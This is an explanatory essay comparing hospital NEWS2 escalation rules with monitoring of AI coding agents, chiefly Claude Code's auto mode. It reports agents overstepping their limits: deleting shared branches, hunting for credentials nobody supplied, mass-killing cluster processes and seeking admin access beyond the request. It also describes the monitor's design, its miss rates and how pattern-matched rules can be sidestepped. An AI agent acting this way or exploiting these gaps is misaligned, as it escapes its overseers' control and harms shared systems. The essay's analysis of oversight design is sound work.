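# Combining risk scores with contextual escalation triggers in AI oversight

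## Scores, triggers and escalation in hospitals and in AI oversight

Escalation means passing a case to a more capable or more expensive check, or stopping it until someone has reviewed it. In hospitals, a nurse escalates a patient's case by calling a doctor, and a doctor does so by calling the intensive care team. Companies that run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) escalate actions by holding a command until a stronger model or a person has examined it. Both settings have far more cases than the reviewers have time for, so someone has to write a rule in advance for choosing which ones they see.

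Escalation rules use two kinds of signal. An aggregate score combines several signs of risk into one number by adding or weighting them. A contextual trigger is a fact about the situation, or a person's stated concern, that causes escalation whatever the score.

Hospital wards need a rule for when to call a medical team, because staff record vital signs too often for a team to come to the bedside each time. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, counted more than 1.1 million scored sets of vital signs over nine months at one Birmingham hospital, about four and a half per patient per day. If staff miss a deteriorating patient, however, that patient may die. According to the Royal College of Physicians, the national incident reporting system received 100 reports in 2017 of patients who died after a deterioration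 that staff may not have recognised or acted on, though some of them might have died even with prompt care.

Asking the user to approve every action is the obvious alternative to a rule for AI agents, but it works badly. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt, without warning, showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, a decline consistent with fatigue. They worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake, so the figures may understate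 how careful a developer would be with a live database.

### How NEWS2 works

An early warning score combines a patient's vital signs into a single number, which hospital staff use to spot patients who are getting worse. The NHS in England uses NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, set out in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). NHS England mandated it for adults in acute hospitals in 2019, but only 64.5% of UK hospitals were using it in 2021, according to Holland and Kellett's *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score* (2023).

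A nurse measures respiration rate, oxygen saturation (how much oxygen the blood carries), systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each of the six scores 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from the healthy range, in either direction if both are dangerous. For example, a temperature of 35.0 °C or below scores 3, and one of 39.1 °C or above scores 2. Consciousness scores either 0, if the patient is alert, or 3, if the patient is newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or doesn't respond at all. A patient who needs supplemental oxygen gets 2 further points, so the highest total is 20. Patients whose lungs chronically retain carbon dioxide have their own saturation scale. The score is not for children under 16 or pregnant women, whose bodies respond differently to acute illness.

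This example uses an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman on the second day after a bowel operation. The scoring bands below come from the Royal College of Physicians' official chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Sign | Her reading | Band on the chart | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | 22 per minute | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 94–95 | 1 |
| Air or oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
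| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 per minute | 91–110 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.9 °C | 36.1–38.0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5 |

None of these readings would cause alarm by itself, but a total of 5 triggers an urgent review. If the nurse gives her oxygen and her saturation rises to 97%, she loses the point for saturation but gains 2 for the oxygen, so the total rises to 6. The score is designed this way because patients who need oxygen are at greater risk. New confusion would add 3 more points and make her case an emergency.

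Adding the signs' scores together makes sense because serious illness seldom disturbs only one sign. A patient can reach 12 points without a single extreme reading, by scoring 2 on every sign except consciousness and another 2 for being on oxygen. Anyone who watched only for extreme readings would miss that patient.

The Royal College of Physicians ties the score to four trigger levels, each with its own responders. Hospitals settle the details locally.

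| Trigger level | Clinical risk | Minimum monitoring | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 1–4 | Low | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
| 3 in any single sign | Low to medium | Hourly | The patient's medical team, usually a ward doctor, reviews urgently, looks for the cause and decides whether to escalate |
| Total of 5–6 | Medium | Hourly | A ward doctor or acute team nurse with skills in acute illness reviews urgently and decides whether to call the critical care team |
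| Total of 7 or more | High | Continuous | A team with critical care skills, including airway management, makes an emergency assessment and usually moves the patient to a higher-dependency unit |

A score of 3 on a single vital sign is a trigger within a scoring system. A total of 3 would ordinarily bring a nurse's assessment, but a patient with a pulse of 135 and otherwise normal readings is seen by a doctor because all 3 points come from one sign. Since 2017 the college has ranked this alert below a total of 5 because it found the alert much less specific.

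The choice of thresholds depended on workload as well as medicine. A system that was too sensitive would have "overwhelmed hospitals", in the words of the Royal College of Physicians, and one that triggered too rarely would have missed the chance to treat patients early. In Holland and Kellett's pooled analysis of published results, acting on a total score of 3 or more means responding to 27% of observations and catching 88% of deaths within 24 hours. At 5 or more the figures are 9% and 73%, and at 7 or more they are 4% and 56%. The college had expected a heavier workload, with about 20% of observations at 5 or more in a typical large hospital, but it took that estimate from a study of emergency patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), who are sicker than most people on a ward.

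The thresholds are thus much better supported by data than the ladder of responders. Holland and Kellett object that the ladder rests on expert opinion and follows the medical training hierarchy, with the least experienced staff seeing the mildest changes, although nobody has shown that a mild change takes less skill to explain. They also suspect that deaths at high scores are the hardest to prevent, in which case a lower threshold might save more lives.

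### Concern that overrides the score

A score cannot reflect a sign that nobody entered. The Royal College of Physicians considered including pain, urine output and age in NEWS2 but left all three out, urine output partly because staff do not measure it routinely for most patients. The College also advises that any concern about a patient's condition should prompt an urgent clinical review, whatever the score, and that concern should always override the score if the attending healthcare professional considers it necessary to escalate.

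Suppose that six hours earlier the woman in the example had a pulse of 92 and otherwise normal readings, for a total score of 1, but the nurse thought the woman looked grey and was oddly quiet. The chart has no row for either observation, and based on the score alone, her next readings would have been due in four to six hours. Under the provisions on concern, the nurse's unease is enough to bring someone to the bedside. Whether such unease identifies patients the score misses is an empirical question.

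The provision on urgent review does not specify whose concern counts, so it can cover a relative or the patient, whereas the override belongs to the professional in attendance. The college says that a professional who thinks the score understates the danger must escalate to a more senior decision-maker. One who thinks it overstates the danger must also go to someone more senior, who then decides whether escalation is warranted. Under this text, a nurse can raise an alarm alone but needs a senior colleague's decision to cancel one. Staff who do not act on a score should record their reasons in the notes.

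### Agents, monitors and suspicion scores

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands. An agent asked to fix a bug may read files, run tests, fetch a web page and send its changes to a team's shared code repository. A monitor is a second program, often another language model, that reviews the agent's actions before or after they take effect.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because reading changes nothing and edits are easy to review later. A monitor examines most other actions before they run. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The engineers remove the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and they remove the contents of files and web pages because an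 attacker could plant instructions there.

A suspicion score is a monitor's estimate of how likely it is that an agent's action is dangerous or unauthorised. It may be a probability or a mark out of ten, and the overseer picks a threshold, much as the college picked 5. Anthropic's monitor begins with a yes or no, which amounts to a score with the threshold already applied. This quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and whatever it flags goes to a slower second pass in which the model reasons before it answers. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the human user. The hospital's ladder similarly starts with a quick check and calls on the scarcest reviewers only at the end.

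A monitor can grade more than the likelihood of danger. When Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model rated the severity of each from 0 to 10, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. It separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A single score can obscure the difference between severity and authorisation, since a very destructive action can be fully authorised.

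A NEWS2 score is also usually easier to break down than a language model's suspicion score. Holland and Kellett note that a doctor called to a patient with a high score has to break it down to work out what is wrong. The NEWS2 chart makes this easy because it shows how many points each sign contributed. A language model's suspicion score is usually one overall judgement on a stretch of text, with no points for individual features, so the reviewer may learn that an action looks bad without learning which feature raised the score.

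Contextual triggers are easier to inspect because each one specifies a fact. Two incidents that Anthropic adapted from its internal log illustrate such facts. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible. In the other, the agent lacked the access it needed partway through a task and began searching settings files for other credentials, which nobody had supplied for the job. The commands look ordinary because programmers delete branches and use credentials all day, but there is reason to stop them when other people depend on the data or the permission belonged to some other task.

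The default settings contain more than twenty rules of this sort, including rules against switching off logs, changing shared resources that the agent did not create, and sending data to a service the user never specified. Some apply regardless of the justification given. For example, Anthropic's monitor should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants this done must leave auto mode or run the command personally. In this design one model both assesses the action and applies the rules, so score and trigger are not separate signals. They could be separated by using a few lines of ordinary software to hold every deletion on a shared server, regardless of a model's assessment.

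AI control researchers study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems might act against their overseers, including how to focus limited review on the most suspicious actions.

### Measuring a rule

We can compare rules using a few measures. The figures below come from Pankhurst and colleagues, who took each patient's first NEWS2 total of each day and checked whether the patient died or had an unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The "dangerous cases" are those with either outcome, and the rule flags any total of 5 or more.

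| Measure | Meaning | Example from Birmingham |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common dangerous cases are before any signal is seen | 580 of 258,678 totals, or 0.22% |
| Sensitivity | The share of truly dangerous cases that the rule flags; the rest are its miss rate | 268 of 580, or 46%, so the miss rate is 54% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless cases that the rule flags | 13,525 of 258,098, or 5.2% |
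| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous | 268 of 13,793, or 1.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more often the signal appears in dangerous cases than in harmless ones | 46.2% divided by 5.2%, or about 8.8 |

Medical papers often report specificity, the share of harmless cases that a rule does not flag, instead of the false-positive rate. Here the specificity is 94.8%.

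The sensitivity of 46% is much lower than the 73% that Holland and Kellett give for the same threshold, but the two analyses count different things. Pankhurst and colleagues used one score a day, included admissions to intensive care, and left out patients with a decision against resuscitation, who accounted for most deaths on the wards. A test's sensitivity is stable only while the cases and the outcome stay the same, although statisticians generally treat it as a stable property of the test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains.

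Positive predictive value shifts even when the test does not, because it depends on the base rate. The likelihood ratio connects the two through odds, a step that Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, teach to doctors:

odds of danger after the signal = odds of danger before the signal × likelihood ratio

In Birmingham, the odds of harm within a day were 580 to 258,098, or about 1 to 445, before considering the score. Being flagged multiplied those odds by 8.8, to about 1 to 50, which is the 1.9% in the table. Even so, only about one flagged patient in fifty came to harm within the day.

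The same calculation gives a sobering result for AI monitors. In Anthropic's tests, the full two-pass check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. That gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 200, far better than that of NEWS2, though the miss rate is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the odds that a flagged action is dangerous are about 1 to 48, so about 98% of blocked actions are harmless. This result depends heavily on the assumed base rate, and nobody knows the true rate for a newly deployed agent.

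Overseers can combine a score and a trigger in two ways. Under an either-positive rule, they escalate if the score or the trigger fires, so the system holds a command if its suspicion score is high or if it would delete shared data. Hospitals using NEWS2 follow this rule when they call a doctor for a total of 5 or for a single 3. In Birmingham, this would have caught 20 more of the 580 dangerous cases but required about 8,000 more reviews. Under a both-positive rule, overseers escalate only if the score and the trigger both fire, so a suspicious command goes through unless it also touches shared data. The college uses this rule for sepsis, calling for a team competent in treating it when a patient has a suspected infection and a total of 5 or more.

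Under an either-positive rule, adding a trigger to a score cannot lower sensitivity or the false-positive rate, because every case the score flagged is still flagged. Under a both-positive rule, adding a trigger cannot raise either rate. The size of each change depends on how often the score and the trigger flag the same cases.

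## Triggers that fire on a single fact

One reason an overseer might let a single fact force an escalation is that the fact may be strong evidence of danger. An open fracture, where the broken bone has come through the skin, needs intravenous antibiotics quickly, and a doctor who sees one doesn't need a score to decide that. In *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025) studied 3,990 adults at an emergency department in Sheffield. Eleven needed antibiotics for an open fracture, and nine of those 11 had a NEWS2 total of 4 or less.

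A single piece of weak evidence may also justify escalation if the possible harm is large enough. Airport staff clear the area around an unattended bag, for example, even though such bags are almost always harmless.

Researchers can test whether a fact is evidence of danger by counting how often it appears in dangerous and harmless cases. Whether a fact raises the stakes enough to justify a review depends on how bad the harm would be and how much work a review takes, and counting past cases settles only part of that. Many triggers in use come with no statement of whether they are justified by evidence or by stakes, which makes them hard to criticise or improve.

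### A single extreme sign as evidence

*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) tested whether patients who score 3 on a single vital sign are in as much danger as those whose total score is 5. The study used the original version of NEWS, which gave no points for new confusion.

The study used 942,887 complete sets of vital signs from 45,678 stays at Portsmouth Hospitals NHS Trust. For each set, it checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or had an unplanned admission to intensive care within 24 hours. At the time, the hospital required staff to escalate only when the total score was 6 or more, and a score of 3 on one vital sign was not enough by itself. The records therefore show what happened to patients the single-score trigger would have flagged when staff were not required to act on it.

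Sicker patients and those who stay longer have more readings, so they would have dominated a simple count. To give each stay equal weight, the researchers randomly drew one set of readings from each stay, calculated the risks, and repeated the draw 10,000 times.

They found that the odds of a bad outcome at a total of 3 from a single sign were about a quarter of those at a total of 5 (odds ratio 0.26). At a total of 4 that included a single 3, the odds were about half of those at a total of 5 (odds ratio 0.53). The original rule required an equally urgent call to a doctor for all three groups.

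Each extra point on the total roughly doubled the risk. At the same total, patients with a single 3 had a somewhat higher risk than patients without one, but this difference was smaller than the effect of an extra point and not statistically significant. Patients with a total of 4 spread over several signs seemed to be at higher risk than patients with a lone 3, though this difference could also have been due to chance. Of these two groups, the rule sent a doctor only to the patients with a lone 3. Of the six signs that can score 3, only a temperature of 35.0 °C or below carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest.

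This is partly because NEWS descends from an earlier score whose designers chose the points so that the total would separate patients likely to die within a day from the rest. They did not design a 3 on one sign to mean more than a 2 on one sign and a 1 on another.

With the hospital's actual pattern of readings, calling a doctor at a total score of 5 or more would have produced 220 escalations a day. Adding the single-sign trigger would have raised that to 307 (40% more) and increased the number of adverse outcomes detected from 2.99 to 3.08 a day (3% more). The total score alone would have produced about 74 escalations for each outcome detected, while the trigger would have added nearly a thousand for each additional outcome.

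The Birmingham figures in the previous section are consistent with this. Among patients whose total was below 5, about 1 in 785 came to harm within a day, compared with about 1 in 400 of the patients in that group who had a single 3. A single 3 therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2, against 8.8 for a total of 5 or more.

The trigger does better in some other settings. In the Sheffield emergency department, Goodacre and colleagues looked for patients who needed time-critical treatment, such as emergency surgery or help with breathing. A total of 5 or more identified 85 of the 164 who did, with 245 false alarms. Adding the single-sign trigger identified 98, with 428 false alarms. That is one more patient found for every 15 extra alarms, far fewer alarms per patient than in Portsmouth, partly because urgent need is much more common among people arriving at an emergency department than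 among patients on a ward. The choice of outcome also matters, because a study that counts only deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions leaves out patients whom prompt treatment saved from all three.

*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens et al., 2025) followed 511 frail older patients in three Belgian hospitals. It too counted urgent treatment as an event. Adding the single-sign trigger to a NEWS total of 5 increased alerts from 523 to 879, raised sensitivity from 30% to 36%, and lowered the positive predictive value from 37% to 26%.

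Some hospitals call an emergency team for a single extreme sign, without calculating a total score. *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency Team Criteria* (Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, 2016) found that some of these systems had a higher sensitivity than a NEWS total of 7 or more, but every one that did also had a lower specificity and would create more work. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* claims in its title that a single-sign system outperforms NEWS, partly because of a lower activation threshold. But a lower threshold will catch more cases with almost any signal, so this explanation does not show that single signs are better evidence.

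### Why the Royal College kept the trigger

According to the Royal College of Physicians, the group that developed NEWS agreed that a pulse of 40 or below, a respiration rate of 8 or below, or a temperature of 35 °C or below "could not be ignored", whatever the patient's total score. The group chose the single-sign trigger because of this judgement, not for statistical reasons. A doctor who leaves such a patient for four hours because the other signs are normal would find the decision hard to defend if the patient died.

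In 2017 the college cited the 40% and 3% figures from Portsmouth when it stopped treating a single 3 as equal to a total of 5. It kept the urgent review by a ward doctor for a single 3, and in the same update it gave new confusion a score of 3, so new confusion alone now triggers that review. If staff cannot tell whether confusion is new, the college tells them to assume that it is. The Portsmouth data cannot show how well this wider trigger works, because staff there did not record new confusion as a separate level of consciousness.

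The college also describes a single 3 as very unusual, but in the Portsmouth data, 3.8% of all readings had a total of 3 or 4 with a single 3. Those readings would have accounted for more than a quarter of all calls to doctors.

Jarvis and colleagues agree with the college that very low blood pressure or very fast breathing may mean that a patient is about to die, and that staff should escalate such cases. But they argue that NEWS gives 3 points for values that are not extreme enough. They suggest a separate, more extreme limit for each sign, perhaps set where the risk matches that of a total score of 5, which would base the trigger on evidence.

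Their study may also understate the danger of a single extreme sign. The hospital encouraged staff to call for help whenever they were worried, and one very abnormal reading may worry a nurse more than several mild ones. If patients with one such reading received treatment sooner, some avoided the outcomes the study counted. The researchers had no record of treatments, so they could not measure this effect. They also studied only one hospital trust.

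The question remains open in official guidance. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, kept the trigger in its 2023 draft guideline on sepsis, where a single 3 calls for a high-priority medical review. In a research recommendation, NICE describes the lack of data on the risk to these patients as a matter "of great concern". Any justification for the trigger therefore has to rest on something other than the strength of the evidence.

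### When the stakes justify a review

Let *p* be the probability that a case will end in harm, *L* the loss that a review would avert, and *c* the cost of the review. Letting the case through costs *p* × *L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, whether or not anything was wrong. A review is therefore worth its cost when

*p* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / *L*.

The threshold for escalating is *c* / *L*. It falls as the possible loss grows.

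Suppose a review costs 20 dollars, perhaps a quarter of an hour of an engineer's time. If the worst outcome is a broken test system that costs 2,000 dollars to rebuild, the threshold probability of harm for a review is 20 / 2,000, or 1 in 100. If it is the loss of a customer database worth 20 million dollars, the threshold is 20 / 20,000,000, or 1 in a million. If a monitor puts the probability of harm at 1 in 1,000 for both actions, the expected loss for the test system is 2 dollars, so the overseer should let that action through. The expected loss for the database is 20,000 dollars, a thousand times the cost of the review, so the overseer should review that action.

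One threshold on the suspicion score cannot work for both the database and the test system. If the overseer sets it at 1 in 100, a command with a 1 in 200 chance of destroying the database runs without review. Lowering it to 1 in a million would force reviewers to examine nearly everything on the test system.

An always-escalate rule is the limiting case. As *L* grows, the threshold *c* / *L* approaches zero and eventually drops below any probability that the monitor could credibly report. The score then makes no difference to the decision, and the overseer may as well write "review every deletion of customer data" and skip the calculation. This happens well before the loss becomes infinite, because very low probabilities are hard to establish. By a standard statistical rule, an overseer who has seen *n* actions of some kind without a single harm can be 95% confident only that the true rate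 of harm is below about 3 / *n*. To show that a class of actions falls below a threshold of 1 in a million, the overseer would need about three million examples in a row without harm, and few organisations have that many for deleting a production database.

A review that takes very little effort has the same effect as a very large loss. Two proposals keep the trigger but reduce *c*. Baeyens and colleagues recommend, for their own geriatric score, that a 3 on any sign should lead a nurse to recheck all the vital signs at once, instead of calling the doctor straight away. Jarvis and colleagues offer a similar option, in which a single 3 would mean more frequent readings but no call.

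So far the formula assumes that the reviewer always stops the harm. If the reviewer stops only a share *r* of harms, and the full loss is *H*, then *L* is *r* × *H*, and the threshold rises to *c* / (*r* × *H*). The paid testers described earlier stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% late in a session. Anthropic ran the same commands through its automatic monitor, which blocked 89% of them. With the cost of a review held at 20 dollars, the thresholds become:

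| Share of harms that the review stops | Threshold for a 2,000-dollar loss | Threshold for a 20-million-dollar loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 89% | 1 in 89 | 1 in 890,000 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 14 | 1 in 136,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50,000 |

A tired reviewer is hardly worth consulting when the potential loss is small. For the largest losses, even a poor reviewer is worth 20 dollars, but a reviewer who stops 13.6% of harms still lets most of them through. If people seldom have a good reason for the action, the overseer does better to refuse it outright than to ask anyone.

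The table also shows a drawback that the simple formula leaves out. Each new trigger adds prompts, and if reviewers miss more as prompts increase, *r* falls for every other trigger too. A trigger that looks worthwhile on its own can therefore make the whole system worse.

The stakes give little reason to escalate on a single 3, because on a hospital ward the worst outcome is much the same for everyone. A patient with a pulse of 135 and one whose total of 4 is spread over four signs could both die. When doctors are short of time, the choice between them depends mainly on probability, and a single 3 is a weak predictor. The best remaining argument for escalating on a single 3 is that a visit may do more good. As Jarvis and colleagues note, it is easier to choose the right treatment when one organ is plainly failing than when several readings are slightly off. Nobody has measured how large that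 advantage is.

The possible losses from an AI agent's actions vary enormously. One command may rename a draft file, and the next may erase a company's records. Stakes can therefore matter much more in deciding which actions need a check.

### Single-fact rules in Claude Code

Auto mode, the setting in which Claude Code works without asking the user to approve each step, sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains read-only tools and commands that the user has allowed in advance, and the second contains edits inside the project folder. The monitor checks only the third tier, which contains everything else, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, and changes to files outside the project.

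This sorting is based on stakes. Anthropic exempts project edits because programmers can easily review them later, which keeps *L* small, not because the agent rarely gets them wrong.

In the third tier, the monitor applies the block rules, which Anthropic divides into four groups. Anthropic does not say which rules are based on evidence and which on stakes, so the last column of the table below is an inference from its examples.

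| Group | Examples | Main reason to block |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting a project's history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Stakes: nobody can undo the loss |
| Degrade security posture | Disabling logs, installing a key that allows later access, changing the agent's own permissions | Both: few tasks require it, and later harm becomes harder to detect |
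| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from outside repositories, searching for usable credentials, sending data to a service the user never specified | Evidence: nothing suggests that the user wanted it |
| Bypass review or affect others | Releasing software to live systems, changing shared resources that the agent did not create | Stakes: the damage falls on people outside the task |

Two incidents inside Anthropic show different reasons for stopping an agent. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units that run programs on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Stopping it made sense even if it was probably right, because a mistake would have done so much damage. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent sought a role with full administrative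 control of the account. The mismatch between the request and the action was itself a sign that something had gone wrong.

There is less evidence for these rules than for those based on vital signs. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents overstepped, and it tuned the monitor to the kinds of mistake it had seen in internal testing. A likelihood ratio compares how often a fact appears in harmful cases with how often it appears in harmless ones, and a log of this sort covers only the harmful cases. Anthropic has published error rates for the monitor as a whole but not for individual rules, so outsiders cannot test "searches for credentials" the way Jarvis and colleagues tested a single score of 3. The stakes-based rules need less of this evidence, because the loss from deleting a backup, for example, is clear without statistics.

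Anthropic has already relaxed at least one rule. The original defaults blocked an agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the version that everyone shares. According to Anthropic's current configuration guide, auto mode now allows this in the repository where the user is working. The monitor still blocks changes that are dangerous because they overwrite history or contain a secret, and it judges changes to branches with names such as "production" or "release" separately.

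In August 2026 Anthropic described a stricter category of block rule, the hard deny, which applies even if the user has specifically asked for the action or a listed exception covers it. Either of those overrides an ordinary block rule, which the guide calls a soft deny. The built-in list of hard denies contains only the ban on sending code or secrets outside, but organisations can add their own rules.

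The main argument for that rule is that the stakes are high, because nobody can recall a password once it has reached a public website. A hard deny also applies whether or not the user consented, so the monitor doesn't have to make that difficult judgement. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the monitor had let through, it found that in most of them the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

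A hard deny can still fail, because the rule is written in ordinary English and a language model has to determine whether it applies. The monitor can miss that a command sends data outside, as it did in 5.7% of artificial test cases before Anthropic described the new category.

For firmer limits, users can write permission rules that ordinary software applies before the monitor sees the action. A deny rule blocks any command that matches a pattern, and nobody else can override one set by an organisation's administrators. An ask rule always prompts a human. These rules don't rely on judging a user's intentions, but they match only the literal text of a command. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a rule for commands that begin with "git push", which sends changes to a shared server. The rule will not match if the agent puts an option between the two words. A rule in plain English covers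 both versions but depends on the monitor's judgement. An organisation with a lot to lose has good reason to use both kinds.

A single fact can stand in for either evidence or stakes, and neither kind of rule specifies which. For example, the monitor by default treats any server with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. The name is a rough guide to how much damage a mistake would do. It is misleading for a harmless copy called "prod-test" and for a vital server named after a planet, so Anthropic lets organisations specify which of their systems are important.

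### Incomplete lists

One objection to these triggers is that nobody can list every dangerous fact in advance. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, suspends permissions that would let the agent run almost any code, and Anthropic acknowledges that "any list" of them "will inevitably be incomplete."

Medicine has the same difficulty. In a response to a NICE consultation on sepsis, one organisation reported that of 131 children who were brought to hospital and died, 19 (15%) had shown none of the listed "red flag" symptoms.

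The objection is decisive against a system that relies on a list alone. It has much less force when the overseer escalates if either the score crosses its threshold or a trigger fires, because the overseer still judges a case by its score when the relevant fact is missing from the list, just as it would without a list. A long list of triggers does harm if it gives people false confidence and they become less careful elsewhere.

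Overseers can also write triggers for effects instead of particular commands. Anthropic tells its monitor to judge an action by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor judges the script's contents, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. A rule against irreversible deletion then covers deletion methods its author never thought of, if the monitor recognises them.

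The most effective solution is to list safe actions instead of dangerous ones, so that an omission leads to an unnecessary check rather than letting a dangerous action go ahead. Auto mode works this way, sending any tool outside its first two tiers to the monitor. By default, it also trusts only the user's working folder and the servers already linked to the project, and treats every other destination as a place where data might leak. Companies therefore get false alarms about their own internal systems until they add those systems to the list.

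Lists of safe actions can fail too, usually because an entry is too broad. In June 2026 Anthropic found that nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules to allow shell commands, and that most of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it runs but keeps narrow ones, which can still allow a destructive option that the user did not foresee. Users who find that risk unacceptable can have the monitor check every shell command, which adds a short delay each time.

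Adding facts after each failure also helps with cases that nobody has listed. When outside testers found attacks that the monitor missed, Anthropic gave it more information about the project and rules on handling data. The monitor then caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set the company had never seen.

A longer list of triggers doesn't help if nobody checks it. Of the 131 children in the NICE consultation, 11 had a red-flag symptom, and staff failed to recognise it.

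## Concern from staff, patients and families as a trigger

Concern works as a trigger when someone volunteers their judgement that a patient is getting worse, whether or not the reason is on a list of red flags. Under NEWS2, concern overrides the score. Because nobody has to explain it, it can cover dangers that a chart's designers never thought of. But it is hard to standardise, because two nurses may disagree about the same patient, and it only works if the person who is worried speaks up.

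### What nurses' worry draws on

*Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies to find out what makes nurses on general wards worry. Some studies asked nurses how they recognise a patient in decline, and others analysed calls that staff made to an emergency team because they were worried. The review extracted 170 terms, merged them into 37 signs and sorted the signs into ten groups. The last column of the table below compares each group with the NEWS2 chart.

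| Group | Examples from the studies | On the NEWS2 chart? |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Noisy breathing, cannot finish a sentence | Partly (rate and oxygen) |
| Circulation | Cold feet, clammy, paler than usual | Partly (pulse and blood pressure) |
| Temperature | Fever, shivering fits | Partly (temperature) |
| Mental state | Vaguer, slower, newly confused | Partly (confusion and consciousness) |
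| Agitation | Restless, pulling out tubes, pressing the buzzer more often | No |
| Pain | New or increasing pain | No |
| Unexpected course | Not eating, swollen abdomen, not recovering as expected | No |
| Patient feels unwell | A feeling of impending doom | No |
| Nurse's own observation | Changed behaviour, a look in the eyes | No |
| Knowing without a reason | Gut feeling | No |

Even in the first four groups, a nurse may notice a change that doesn't add to the score. NEWS2 gives 0 for any respiration rate from 12 to 20, so a rise from 13 to 19 overnight doesn't change the score, but a nurse who knows the patient can compare the new rate with the night before. Several of the 18 studies described worry about small changes like this, and seven reported worry before the vital signs had worsened.

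Most of this evidence is retrospective, which Douw and colleagues warn may have biased it. Nurses are more likely to remember a patient they worried about who then collapsed than one they worried about who was fine. Without a count of these false alarms, nobody can work out a false-positive rate.

Hospitals also differ in how much weight they give to worry. Among the emergency systems in the review, six of the seven in Australia let staff call for help because of worry alone, while the three British ones used an aggregate score with no provision for it. Other hospitals add worry to the score. Douw and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to call early, because the vital signs must then be deteriorating too.

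### The Worry Factor study

To count false alarms, researchers have to record how worried nurses are about every patient, including those who do well. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues did this in *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. At the start of each shift, nurses gave every patient a "Worry Factor" from 0 to 4, and updated it if their opinion changed. A 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, and 2, 3 and 4 meant increasing worry. The study covered 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one nursing shift).

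Serious worry was rare. Nurses began a shift with a rating of 3 or 4 only 82 times, although they raised a rating to one of those levels 405 times during a shift. The likelihood ratio for a transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours was 17.8 for a rating of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a rating of 4 alone. (The paper's discussion attaches the higher figure to both ratings, but its results do not.)

The study recorded 169 serious events, or about one for every 184 patient-shifts, which is a base rate of roughly 0.5%. If a patient's chance of going to intensive care is 0.5%, the odds are 1 to 199. A rating of 3 or 4 changes them as follows:

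odds after the rating = 1/199 × 17.8 = 0.089, or about 1 to 11

probability = 0.089 / 1.089 = 8.2%

About one in 12 such patients would go to intensive care within a day. With a rating of 4, the same calculation gives about one in six (17%).

These figures are somewhat high for the Mayo wards, because only 76 of the 169 events were transfers to intensive care. Another 86 were calls to a rapid response team, which treats ward patients who suddenly get worse, and seven were cardiac or respiratory arrests. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the base rate for transfers alone at 0.15% per patient-day. At that rate, the risk of transfer was 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4 and 5.8% after a 4, so even patients with the most worrying rating usually stayed on the ward.

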